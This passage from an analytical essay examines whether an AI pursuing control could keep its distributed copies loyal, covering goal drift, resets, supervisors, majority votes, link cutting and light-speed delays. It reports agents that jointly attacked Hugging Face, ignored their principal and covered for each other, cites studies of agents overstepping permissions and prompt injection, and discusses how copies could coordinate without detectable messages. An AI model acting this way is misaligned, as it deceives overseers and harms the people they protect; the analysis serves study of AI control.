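Wijk and his colleagues also describe the limits of their investigation. They could not run the internal model or investigate how training had produced its behaviour. Their data covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine and redacted some details. Because the transcripts were so long, they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. These readers made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators warn that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, and they can't rule out that the agents lied.

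The broad facts are more certain than the motives attributed to the agents. Large numbers of copies of a model can organise themselves without an appointed leader, and some will damage their own prospects to help the group. It is much less clear whether they would serve a centre in the same way. The agents mostly followed coordinators whose assignments suited the goals they already had, so the incident didn't test whether they would obey orders that conflicted with those goals.

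The agents had a principal with real authority, OpenAI, but they ignored its instructions about how to solve the exercises. None of them reported the others. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

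## How copies drift apart and what could hold them together

Premise 4 claims that copies that begin with one goal will keep it while they work in different places. Damage to the weights is a minor danger, since engineers can store the file in many places and repair it with error-correcting codes. But Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman later wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, points out that these codes don't prevent changes that arise when a program runs correctly. A copy has to learn about its surroundings to be useful. Learning may change the concepts that define its goal, and it may also shift the copy's values if, as Hanson suspected, they are not separable from the rest of what it knows. A copy ordered to protect the Company's trade would act differently if it came to count the captains' private voyages as part of that trade.

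### How copies that start alike come to differ

Ordinary work gives each copy a different context, and stored memories make the differences last. When a context fills up, the software usually replaces the older part with a summary, and many systems also keep notes for later runs to read. A mistaken judgement in those notes can affect later runs. The goal can also get lost. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose later contexts no longer contain the goal from one that still has the goal but fails to connect it with the thing it concerns. The first failure can happen even when every context is short.

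Outsiders can also add to a copy's context by hiding an instruction in a web page, email or file that the copy will read, a technique called prompt injection. Agents can also exceed their permissions when nobody has tried to mislead them. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 office and technical tasks. Each task could be done within the agent's permissions, but also offered a tempting shortcut outside them. In one example, an agent that had all the contact details it needed for a follow-up email also searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The models that completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of their runs. The shortcuts were rarely necessary, since on 86 per cent of the tasks at least one run succeeded without overstepping. The tasks were a deliberate stress test, so these rates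 are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

If each outpost trains its copy further on local work, the weights diverge as well. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. When the tasks were new to the model, training changed its language, and models of the same type trained from different random seeds had more trouble understanding one another. This is a change in language rather than goals, but it would weaken an advantage that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to have, their ability to understand each other's very short messages.

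Copies may also run different versions of the model, or follow different orders, if an update reaches some before others. Even an agent that has received the new orders may not follow them properly. In the tests in *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), agents did worse when a user revised or withdrew parts of a request midway than when they received only the final request. They often dropped a cancelled goal correctly, but a common mistake on one set of tasks was to use the new value in the wrong place.

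### How far goals shift in tests

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The instructions set one goal, either high profits or low carbon emissions, and every stock served one goal or the other. For 30 trading quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The researchers ran each test 20 times and scored the agent's purchases by comparing them with what it did without pressure:

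drift = share of budget invested as instructed without pressure − share invested as instructed under pressure

An agent's drift score is how much less of its budget it puts into the right stocks under pressure than when left alone, so a drop from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.2. The four models, which are now old, scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal", and to ignore the other, reduced the drift in every case.

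In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards low emissions, and then switch back. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. The agents were generally worse at selling their old holdings than at choosing new ones.

The agents seem to have been imitating their own past behaviour. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so context length was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' responses with random text, drift increased with the number of such responses. Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. If they are right, a copy that has spent months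 on one job may keep doing it after the centre has ordered something else.

Later models resist pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models released up to late 2025. All except GPT-4o mini kept to their goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the better models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its record in their contexts. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. When the record included a temporary goal that had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. In a simulated emergency room, most of the models recovered, so the effect depends on the task.

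Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would notice new orders. After 15 quarters, they reversed the goal in an agent's standing instructions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting was much better at switching.

Long real jobs can change how a model behaves, even without pressure. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of a 9,643-step coding agent session at 12 points and gave these copies to 23 models. They then asked questions unrelated to the task, such as which programming language the model liked best. After the session, models that normally say they have no preferences were more likely to name a favourite. The researchers also rated how closely each model kept to the usual manner of an assistant, on a scale from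 0 to 3. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after filler text.

This is a change of manner, and the models' goals may not have changed. The models were also reading a Claude model's transcript, not their own work. When Ding and colleagues extended the study to 57 sessions, the average size of the change depended on which model did the scoring, and the five judges they compared disagreed even on its direction. The judges did agree on which models changed more than others, and models from the same company could differ widely. Among the Claude models in the 23-model test, the fall ranged from about zero to 0.83 points. The same work might therefore affect an AI's outposts differently if they ran different versions.

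### Inconsistency without a new goal

A copy can also fail its centre without wanting anything different. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate a model's errors into bias, which is the same mistake repeated, and variance, which is mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

The colonels who seized Mukden were biased in this sense, because they would have wanted Manchuria on any day. An official who made a different mistake each day would have high variance.

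Hägele and colleagues tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question or task. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, partly because harder questions take longer. But even on a single question or task, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, although their average scores were about the same. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

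Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing the wrong goal. A centrally run AI would then have fewer outposts that pursued their own goals, as Itagaki did, and more that each acted slightly foolishly in a different way. However, the tests had clear right answers, and the researchers warn that bias, or consistent error, could come to dominate if developers train models towards a badly specified goal.

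### What a reset costs

Shulman's remedy is to regularly replace each copy with a fresh one. This removes the effects of the old copy's context, and restoring the original weights undoes any local training. But replacement also discards the local knowledge that the centre sent the copy to gather.

Suppose a copy needs two days to learn a new post and has a 1 per cent chance of drifting each day. If the centre resets it every four days, it spends half its time learning and has about a 4 per cent chance of drifting before each reset. If the centre resets it every 20 days, it spends only a tenth of its time learning, but the chance of drift rises to about 18 per cent.

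Ding and colleagues found some evidence that the context lost in a reset is useful. They asked three models for the next step in a programming job. The models got the details right more often when their context held the earlier work on that job than when it held a session of similar length about something else. This advantage was weaker when missing or unreadable answers counted as failures.

Shulman had a partial solution to the loss of knowledge when copies are reset. Once a copy has learned what a job requires, the operator can save its new state and use that for a series of short tasks. The saved state also keeps any drift that occurred during the learning, so someone has to test it again. Each outpost would need its own saved state, and a new one whenever local conditions changed much. Forgetting is useful for some posts. Shulman imagined rival countries letting in each other's AI inspectors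 because regular resets would keep the inspectors from carrying secrets home.

How often copies should be reset depends on how drift develops, and studies have found different patterns. Arike and colleagues found more drift after longer temporary phases, which favours frequent resets. Ding and colleagues found that the change in manner was already present at their first checkpoint and then declined slightly, so a fresh copy might soon become like the one it replaced. Resets also can't remove a planted instruction from a file that the next copy has to read.

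Reminding a model takes less effort than resetting it. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens in which they told the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it the desired answer format. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models, whereas replacing the older context with a summary had no reliable effect. Repeating the instructions worked equally well, so the wording may not matter much. The researchers did not test whether a reminder would also restore a lost goal.

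### Fresh judges and supervisors

Forethought accepts that an institution can't constantly reset every system and still act competently. One of its alternatives is to let the working copy keep its knowledge but refer hard or important decisions to a fresh one. The fresh copy would start from the original state, learn only the facts it needed for that decision, and give its judgement.

Such a judge depends on its briefing. If the copy at the outpost writes the briefing, the centre is in the same position as the Cabinet that learned about the Zulus mainly from Frere. Forethought therefore suggests starting several fresh copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, and letting them discuss the case and comment on how to brief the others. This could expose a judgement that depended on which argument came first, but it could not supply a fact that the outpost copy had left out. The process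 also takes time that the outpost may not have.

For everyday work, Forethought proposes supervisors that have seen less than the copies they supervise and so have had less chance to drift. A copy doing research might need a supervisor's approval for each new idea or design. The supervisor could not always judge whether an action was the best available, but it could block a disastrous one.

A supervisor who knows less can also block good actions. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a common failure in teams of AI agents is that the agent that checks work rejects work that already meets the team's goal, because it puts too much weight on its own task of keeping out anything doubtful. When disloyalty is rare, such a supervisor can block many more sound actions than disloyal ones. Suppose one action in a thousand is disloyal, and a supervisor catches 90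 per cent of those but rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would catch nine disloyal ones and block about 500 sound ones.

Supervising copies brings back much of the enforcement work that Sotala's perfectly cooperative minds would have avoided. Forethought can accept this because it imagines an institution that already dominates the world and can tolerate slow, wasteful precautions. An AI still fighting for control would have to assign supervision to copies it could have used elsewhere.

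Forethought also considers where the supervisors should get their understanding of the goal. Each supervisor could keep its own, or all could check whether the working copies were trying to follow a central interpretation. A central interpretation keeps outposts from slowly developing different versions of the goal, and a copy that meets an unfamiliar case can ask for a ruling. But if the central interpreter goes wrong, everyone else follows it. Forethought suggests having several interpreters settle their disagreements before anyone uses the result.

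All these remedies require a working link between the outpost and whoever resets, judges or supervises it. An outpost with enough computers could store a tested state and run its own judges, but those judges would rely on the same local sources of information as the copy they were judging, and the centre could not check either the judges or the copy. A copy could act alone without a link, but its drift would then go uncorrected.

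Forethought thinks an institution with all its precautions in place could more likely than not eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to, but admits that it has no arguments that "exclude all possible sources of drift". If avoiding drift mattered enough, an institution could keep its systems away from troubling ideas, or even stop technological change. That might preserve a settled state for a very long time, but an AI trying to take over new territory can't avoid unfamiliar situations.

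### Loyalty in small and large groups

Hanson's reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, adds a reason to expect more trouble as the number of outposts grows. He observes that successful systems often achieve much shared value and loyalty on a small scale but far less on a large one. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family or species do, and the members of a team or firm agree more than those of a nation. He finds this unsurprising because the parts of a large system adapt to local circumstances.

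Hanson's examples are all biological or human, and none of those groups could restore its members from a saved file. A thousand fresh copies of an AI are as alike as two, but once they have worked in a thousand places, the centre has a thousand different histories to check, and the comparison becomes more relevant. Hanson also doubts that the effort would be worthwhile, since property rights, contracts and trade already let people with different values cooperate. That argument is weaker for an empire at war, which needs its soldiers to obey and can't easily get that obedience by trading with its enemies.

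### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Drift that affects copies at random is the easiest kind to correct. The centre can put the same question to several copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority, as Forethought suggests. If each of five copies is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are wrong together is

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

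or about 0.9 per cent. But copies of one model may also make common-cause errors, meaning mistakes they make together because they share a flaw. Suppose half of each copy's errors come from a flaw that affects all five at once. In 5 per cent of cases the vote is then unanimous and wrong. The copies' separate errors add about 0.1 per cent, for a total of roughly 5.1 per cent.

| Copies voting | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority if half of each copy's errors are shared |
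|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Adding copies can't bring the last column below 5 per cent. Hägele and colleagues observed the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. They add that averaging is impractical for most real-world actions, because an agent usually can't undo one attempt and try again. Five copies can still vote beforehand on whether to attack a town.

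Cao and colleagues provide some evidence that repeated runs of a model share their mistakes. They describe the overstepping in their tests as persistent, which they measure by comparing the share of tasks on which at least one run overstepped with the share of all runs that did. If half of all runs overstepped, three attempts at each task would produce at least one violation on 87.5 per cent of the tasks if the errors were independent, but on only 50 per cent if the model overstepped on the same tasks every time.

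Because copies work in different contexts, they don't share every error. In July 2026, at least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face while hundreds took part. The centre could also include different models in the vote, but they might not share its goals as exactly as its copies do. They also might not make very different mistakes, since Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable.

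The similarity that makes copies loyal also makes them vulnerable to the same attack. Suppose an enemy has a trick with a 10 per cent chance of working on any commander, and tries it at 100 outposts. If a different person commands each outpost, the trick will work at around ten of them, and the empire will probably survive. If exact copies command them all in nearly identical contexts, the trick will usually work nowhere, but one time in ten it will work almost everywhere. An enemy who obtained a copy of the weights could also test tricks in private until one worked, then use it on every outpost at once. When Clive's junior officers agreed to resign together in 1766, he still had senior officers who thought differently, but a centre whose officers were all copies of one model might have no such officers to send in their place.

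## When links are cut, jammed or watched

The remedies for drift depend on premise 5, that the links stay open and no outsider can read or forge the messages. Anyone fighting the AI would have good reason to cut the links, or to listen in, since the messages may reveal where the copies are and what they plan to do.

### Two generals and a messenger

An unreliable link can stop even two loyal commanders who agree on everything from coordinating. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse an example the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two divisions of an army occupy two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone. They have no plan yet, and neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger,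 who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured.

General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he can't attack yet. B sends the messenger back with a confirmation, which also arrives, but B doesn't know that, and he knows that A won't attack without it. A must therefore confirm the confirmation, and then he doesn't know whether that message arrived. Even though every message gets through, whoever sent the last one can't be sure that it did.

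A short proof shows that exchanging more messages would not help. If some number of delivered messages were enough, there would be a smallest such number. The general who sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other must attack even if it did not arrive. One fewer message would therefore be enough, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. The smallest number cannot be zero either, because B would then know nothing of the attack.

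The generals lack common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. Halpern and Moses prove that when any message may fail, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives a related theorem that when a message may take any length of time, the sender and receiver can never have common knowledge that it has arrived. A jammer who only delays messages can therefore prevent common knowledge, just as one who destroys them can.

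Halpern and Moses point out that processors working from a single shared memory don't have this problem, because whatever one of them knows from that memory is common knowledge among them all. An AI that ran at one site could be built this way, so the difficulty comes from having outposts.

### When the generals weigh the odds

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a long chain of confirmations may be no help at all, even to commanders who, like real ones, will act on good odds without certainty.

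Suppose two copies of the AI face an enemy who is strong with probability 0.51 and weak with probability 0.49. *Rubinstein's Proof*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses these figures. Only the first copy can see whether the enemy is strong or weak. If the enemy is weak, the first copy's computer automatically sends the second a message. Both computers then automatically confirm everything they receive until a message is lost, which happens to one in ten. If both copies attack a weak enemy, each earns 2 points. A copy that attacks alone or attacks a strong enemy loses 4, and a copy that does not attack earns nothing.

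If the second copy has received no message, the enemy is probably strong, so it stays put. Now suppose the enemy is weak but the first copy has received no confirmation. Either its message was lost (probability 0.1) or the message arrived and the confirmation was lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that the message never arrived is 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53 per cent, and in that case the second copy is staying put. Even if the second copy would otherwise attack, the first can expect

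−4 × 0.53 + 2 × 0.47 ≈ −1.2

so it stays put too. The second copy, having sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, faces the same odds about its own last message, and so does each copy at every later stage. Neither ever attacks, even after a hundred confirmations. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result survives a more realistic timing of messages and some versions with more than two players.

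The result depends on each player counting only its own losses. Suppose instead that the copies share a goal, so that a lone attack costs them both 4 points. The centre has told the first copy to attack whenever the enemy is weak, and the second to attack if it has received any message. If the first copy gets no confirmation, it still expects to lose about 1.2 points by attacking. But it expects to lose about 1.9 by holding back, because there is a 47 per cent chance that the second copy will attack alone. So it attacks, and when the enemy is weak the two attack together nine times in ten. Loyal copies can't achieve certainty, and neither can the generals, but because the copies share their losses they can follow a rule that selfish ones would abandon.

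### Repeating the message

Repeating a message makes it more likely to get through. If the first copy sends the same message five times, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The generals' theorem shows that coordination over an unreliable link can't be certain, but few commanders need certainty. Halpern and Moses describe weaker states of knowledge that practical systems can often reach, such as those that let everyone act within a fixed time of one another.

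When a link is jammed, an order has to be repeated more times to get through reliably. If a jammer raises the loss rate to 90 per cent, five repeats all fail 59 per cent of the time, and it takes 110 to bring that risk back to about one in 100,000. Sending that many may still be practical for a short order.

A deliberate cut is worse than random losses because the failures are no longer independent. If there is one chance in a thousand that the enemy has severed the only cable, an order has at least that chance of failing, however often the centre repeats it. A second cable helps only if the enemy can't cut both. Majority votes among copies with a shared flaw were limited in the same way, because the copies' errors weren't independent either.

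### How real links fail

Cloudflare delivers web pages for many sites, so it can see when traffic from a country disappears. Its review *Cable cuts, storms, and DNS* (2026) counts more than 180 disruptions in 2025. The six cases in the table, from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, come from that review, Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), and Help Net Security's summary of later Cloudflare data, *Cloudflare reveals what's behind major internet outages* (2026).

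| Place and start | Cause | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 25 November 2025 | Cable cut | 6 hours | One provider, Digicel, offline |
| Saint Lucia, 21 June 2026 | Cable cut | Nearly a day | National traffic down about 60% |
| Republic of Congo, 15 March 2026 | Unexplained, during an election | About 60 hours | Traffic near zero |
| Uganda, 13 January 2026 | Government order before an election | Just over 4 days, then partial service | Traffic near zero |
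| Iran, 28 February 2026 | Government shutdown during a war | 88 days | Traffic well below 1% of normal |
| United Arab Emirates, 1 March 2026 | Drone strikes on Amazon data centres | Months | Failed connections, then low traffic |

Where there are several cables, a cut usually slows traffic without stopping it. In September 2025, failures on two cables near Jeddah in the Red Sea slowed connections in India, Pakistan and the Emirates, but Microsoft said that traffic not crossing the Middle East was unaffected, according to TRT World's *Red Sea cable cuts paralyse internet access in Asia, Middle East*. When links from the Philippines to Singapore and Hong Kong failed a year later, the provider PLDT soon rerouted most of the affected traffic, though other customers were warned of slow or intermittent service, according to Status Is Down's *Philippine submarine-cable outage slows internet; PLDT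 reroutes most affected traffic* (2026). In Syria, however, damage to a cable to Egypt severely disrupted service across the country, and the state operator blamed sabotage, as Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reports.

Governments caused the longest losses of traffic. An outpost in Iran that lost its link on 28 February would have waited more than 59 days for an order, longer than letters took to go by steamer from Bombay to London in 1830. But the outpost might have kept its link, because Iran seems to have filtered traffic while leaving the country connected, so selected users could still reach approved sites. A government that used an AI to rule could presumably put the AI's outposts on the approved list. A shutdown like this matters more for an AI working against the government.

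The strikes on Amazon are the closest case to an attack on the outposts themselves. Drones hit two of its sites in the Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings, power supplies and equipment, and the water used to fight the fires caused some of the damage. Amazon urged customers to back up their data or move their work to other regions. Copies of an AI could also move if there were spare computers elsewhere. But a copy sent to run a port in the Emirates would still need some link to the port.

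Protection against forged messages can also break a link. A centre could have its copies reject any order without a valid digital signature. On 5 May 2026 the registry for Germany's .de web addresses made a mistake while replacing its cryptographic keys and began issuing invalid signatures. Systems that checked the signatures could not look up any .de address for several hours, although the network was working normally. A similar mistake at an AI's centre could make every loyal copy reject genuine orders at the same time.

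### Cutting the internet on purpose

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers whether people could cut a rogue AI off from the whole internet. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world and poses a catastrophic threat. He looks only at measures that the United States might carry out alone and quickly, and leaves out more local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

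The United States could try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that tell other networks how to reach them. This could make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the United States would have to control almost all of these companies at once, and many are abroad. The servers at the top of the domain name system, which turns names into numerical addresses, seem easier to shut down. Twelve organisations run them, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Without these servers, most look-ups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the records expired. But the name system exists mainly for human convenience, and Vermeer doubts that losing it would stop a capable AI.

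Physical disconnection would be harder to get round, but also much harder to do. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites, connections within countries and the private networks of large companies would remain.

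A shutdown would do people enormous harm. His examples of what it would disrupt include industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions, and he expects massive economic harm if there is no preparation. The shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove it, and to coordinate that work without the internet. He concludes that the existing technical options are unlikely to be reliable, which makes it more important to prevent such a crisis and to plan with other countries beforehand.

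Vermeer's doubts give premise 5 some support, since they suggest that an enemy could rarely cut every link. But a partial cut would still do damage, because reports need much more capacity than orders. A link that carries 1,000 bits a second can deliver an order of 200 characters in about two seconds. Sending an hour of ordinary video, recorded at five million bits a second, would take 208 days, about as long as the directors' salt letter took to reach Calcutta. The centre would be in the position London was in with convoy PQ 17, able to give orders but no longer able to see everything its copies saw.

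How much cutting the network would help a defender depends on which side needs it more. A government that has to warn its citizens, pay its soldiers and talk to its allies might be worse off after a week without the internet than an AI whose outposts had stored their instructions.

### Dönitz and the listeners

A link can be a weakness even when it works perfectly. In the Second World War, Admiral Karl Dönitz directed Germany's U-boats in the Atlantic by radio from a headquarters on land, for a time near Lorient on the French coast. He spread boats in a line across a convoy's expected path. The first boat to sight the convoy reported its position, then followed it and kept reporting while headquarters ordered the others to gather. Once they arrived, each captain decided when to attack.

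This was a sensible division of work. A single boat could see only a small patch of ocean, so headquarters had to bring the group together, but the captains knew best what was happening around the convoy. The boats sank a great many ships this way, but they and headquarters had to exchange a steady stream of radio messages, which anyone with a receiver could pick up.

Direction finding let the Allies locate a U-boat without decoding its messages. Stations on shore took bearings on its transmission, and two or more bearings gave an approximate position. Later in the war, many escort ships also carried direction finders. When a U-boat reported a convoy, an escort could head along the bearing and force the boat to dive, which often made it lose contact before other U-boats arrived.

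Meanwhile British codebreakers at Bletchley Park learned to read the U-boat messages, which the Germans enciphered on Enigma machines. They read them fairly regularly from the summer of 1941, and the Admiralty used what they found to steer convoys around the lines of waiting U-boats. In February 1942 the Atlantic boats adopted a more complex machine, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. In 1943 American aircraft used decrypted messages to find U-boats where headquarters had told them to meet for fuel. Dönitz suspected more than once that the enemy was reading his signals, but investigators decided that the cipher was secure and looked for other explanations, such as radar.

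In May 1943 the Germans lost about 40 U-boats, and Dönitz withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to codebreaking, since the Allies also had more escorts, better radar and aircraft that could now cover the middle of the ocean. The Germans were also reading one of the Allies' main convoy ciphers until that summer. Both sides had to send messages to command their forces, and those messages gave away their plans.

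An AI would have much better ciphers than Enigma, and an enemy probably couldn't count on breaking them. But a listener who can't read a message may still learn where it came from, when it was sent, and how much traffic went with it. A sudden burst of messages to three outposts near a border would be a warning. If an order were repeated 110 times to get past a jammer, each repetition would also give direction finders another chance to take a bearing.

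The owner of the computers may not need to break a cipher to read what AI agents send each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote to one another through a service that ran inside their owner's systems, and investigators could later read most of their messages. The owner had the means to watch the link but did not notice in time.

### Acting without messages

Copies of one model may be able to avoid many of these dangers by exchanging very few messages, which would leave little to cut, jam or overhear. They could agree on a plan before they separated, and each could predict what the others would do from what it would do in their place. The two generals' problem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the generals have made no plan. If they had agreed to attack at dawn on Tuesday while they were still in the same camp, they would not have needed the messenger.

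Halpern and Moses's theorem allows processors to have common knowledge of things put into them before they join the system, which for copies would include their standing orders. A shared clock can also give everyone with access to it common knowledge of the time. So copies with good clocks and the same orders could begin an operation together without communicating. Identical weights would help in cases the orders didn't mention, if the copies were observing the same situation.

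The difficulty begins when one copy learns something the others don't know. Suppose an eastern and a western copy have orders to attack at dawn, and the western copy may discover overnight that the enemy has received reinforcements. A joint attack gains 10 points if there are no reinforcements and loses 20 if there are. A lone attack loses 10 either way, and staying put scores 0.

With a working link, the western copy would report any reinforcements and both would stay put. Without one, the best they can do, unless reinforcements are likely, is for the eastern copy to attack anyway and the western copy to attack only if it has seen none. If the chance of reinforcements is q, the expected scores are

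with a link: 10(1 − q)

in silence: 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

| Chance of reinforcements | In silence | With a link |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 8 | 9 |
| 30% | 4 | 7 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 |

The eastern copy can predict perfectly what the western copy will do if it sees reinforcements and what it will do if it doesn't, but it can't work out whether the western copy has seen them, however long it thinks.

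The table also shows that the reply is a good one for a short operation with few likely surprises, where silence does almost no harm. Governing a territory for months is different, because the copy at an outpost will keep discovering things its orders don't cover. Each copy could deal with local surprises by itself, as a drone must when it loses its signal. But when a discovery at one outpost should change what another does, copies following a fixed plan can only guess at what the others have found.

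The copies could agree beforehand on what to do if they hear nothing, but an enemy who knows which default they chose can exploit it by cutting the link. If the order is to attack unless told to stop, a warning won't get through, and the eastern copy may attack alone. If the order is to wait unless told to attack, the attack won't happen.

If copies of the AI can predict one another without communicating, an enemy who steals the weights and the standing orders might be able to run a copy and make the same predictions. Bletchley Park had to break Dönitz's messages as he sent them, but this enemy could study the AI's plan before any outpost acted.

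## How the speed of light limits a fast-thinking AI

Even a link that nobody cuts or jams can't carry a message faster than light. On Earth, light is fast enough that people rarely notice the wait. But an AI might think much faster than people do, so a delay too short for a human to notice could interrupt a great deal of its thinking. The experienced delay is the time a human would need to do the thinking that the AI could do while it waits:

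experienced delay = round-trip time × how many times faster than a human the AI thinks

New York and Sydney are about 16,000 km apart. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives 70 per cent of the speed of light as the typical signal speed in optical fibre. At that speed, a message and its answer would take just over 150 milliseconds along a perfectly direct cable. Real cables take longer routes, so the 160 milliseconds used in the table is still optimistic. The table also gives the delays for radio or laser signals to the Moon, to Mars at its farthest from Earth, and to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun.

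| Route | Actual round trip | At 1,000 times human speed | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Sydney | 0.16 seconds | 2 min 40 s | 27 minutes | Almost 2 days |
| Earth to the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 7 hours | 30 days |
| Earth to Mars | 44 minutes | 1 month | 10 months | 84 years |
| Earth to Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 8,500 years | 85,000 years | 8.5 million years |

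An AI on Earth that thought 10,000 times as fast as a human would therefore wait for an answer from Mars about as long as the directors of a trading company waited to hear from India. To match the 434 days Calcutta waited for its answer about the salt trade, the AI would have to think roughly 14,000 times as fast as a human if its outpost were on Mars, and more than 200 million times as fast if it were in Sydney.

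Better engineering can't shorten this delay much. Even at the full speed of light, a signal would take 107 milliseconds to travel from New York to Sydney and back. Sandberg points out that communication has essentially reached its physical limit while computing is still far from its limit, so the delay an AI experiences is likely to grow.

The speed-up factor is easiest to interpret for a brain emulation, which does the same thinking as a human in less time. Other kinds of AI may read a report thousands of times faster than a person but be hardly any faster at some other task, so no single number describes their speed.

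### Fast minds that live close together

Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that light is roughly a million times as fast as a jet plane. If a digital mind thought a million times as fast as a human, sending itself across the world as data would seem to take it about as long as the same trip by plane seems to take a person. Calling someone far away would take as long as going there, although a call would need less bandwidth. He suggests that minds this fast would move near one another if they had much to discuss, and that a team's members might live on computers in the same building.

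If Bostrom's dwarf-planet-sized computer thought a million times as fast as a human, the ten milliseconds its signals take to make a round trip would feel like nearly three hours. To keep the experienced delay to ten milliseconds, no two parts could be more than about 1.5 metres apart.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", most of which run at about 1,000 times human speed. He calculates that these ems must be within 15 km of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because the signal delay has to be shorter than their reaction time. A human reacts in about a tenth of a second, so an em would react in a ten-thousandth, which is enough time for light to travel 15 km and back. A large city would fit within this limit. Physical transport even across the city would seem very slow to ems, and Hanson expects this to encourage local production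 and strongly discourage space travel.

Hanson also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among ems, partly because leaders could run faster than their subjects. In *Fast Em Bosses*, he suggests that a single very fast em might fill the top thousand or more management posts in a large organisation. A centrally run AI could use this arrangement instead of a headquarters made of many copies that have to share their findings. But delays over shorter distances would also matter to a faster centre. Hanson thinks that as firms and cities spread out, at least their peak speeds would fall. He estimates that the cost of an em would rise roughly in proportion to its speed up to perhaps a million times human speed, and more steeply beyond that. If he is right, it would rarely be worth running an AI on Earth fast enough for it to face a wait like Calcutta's.

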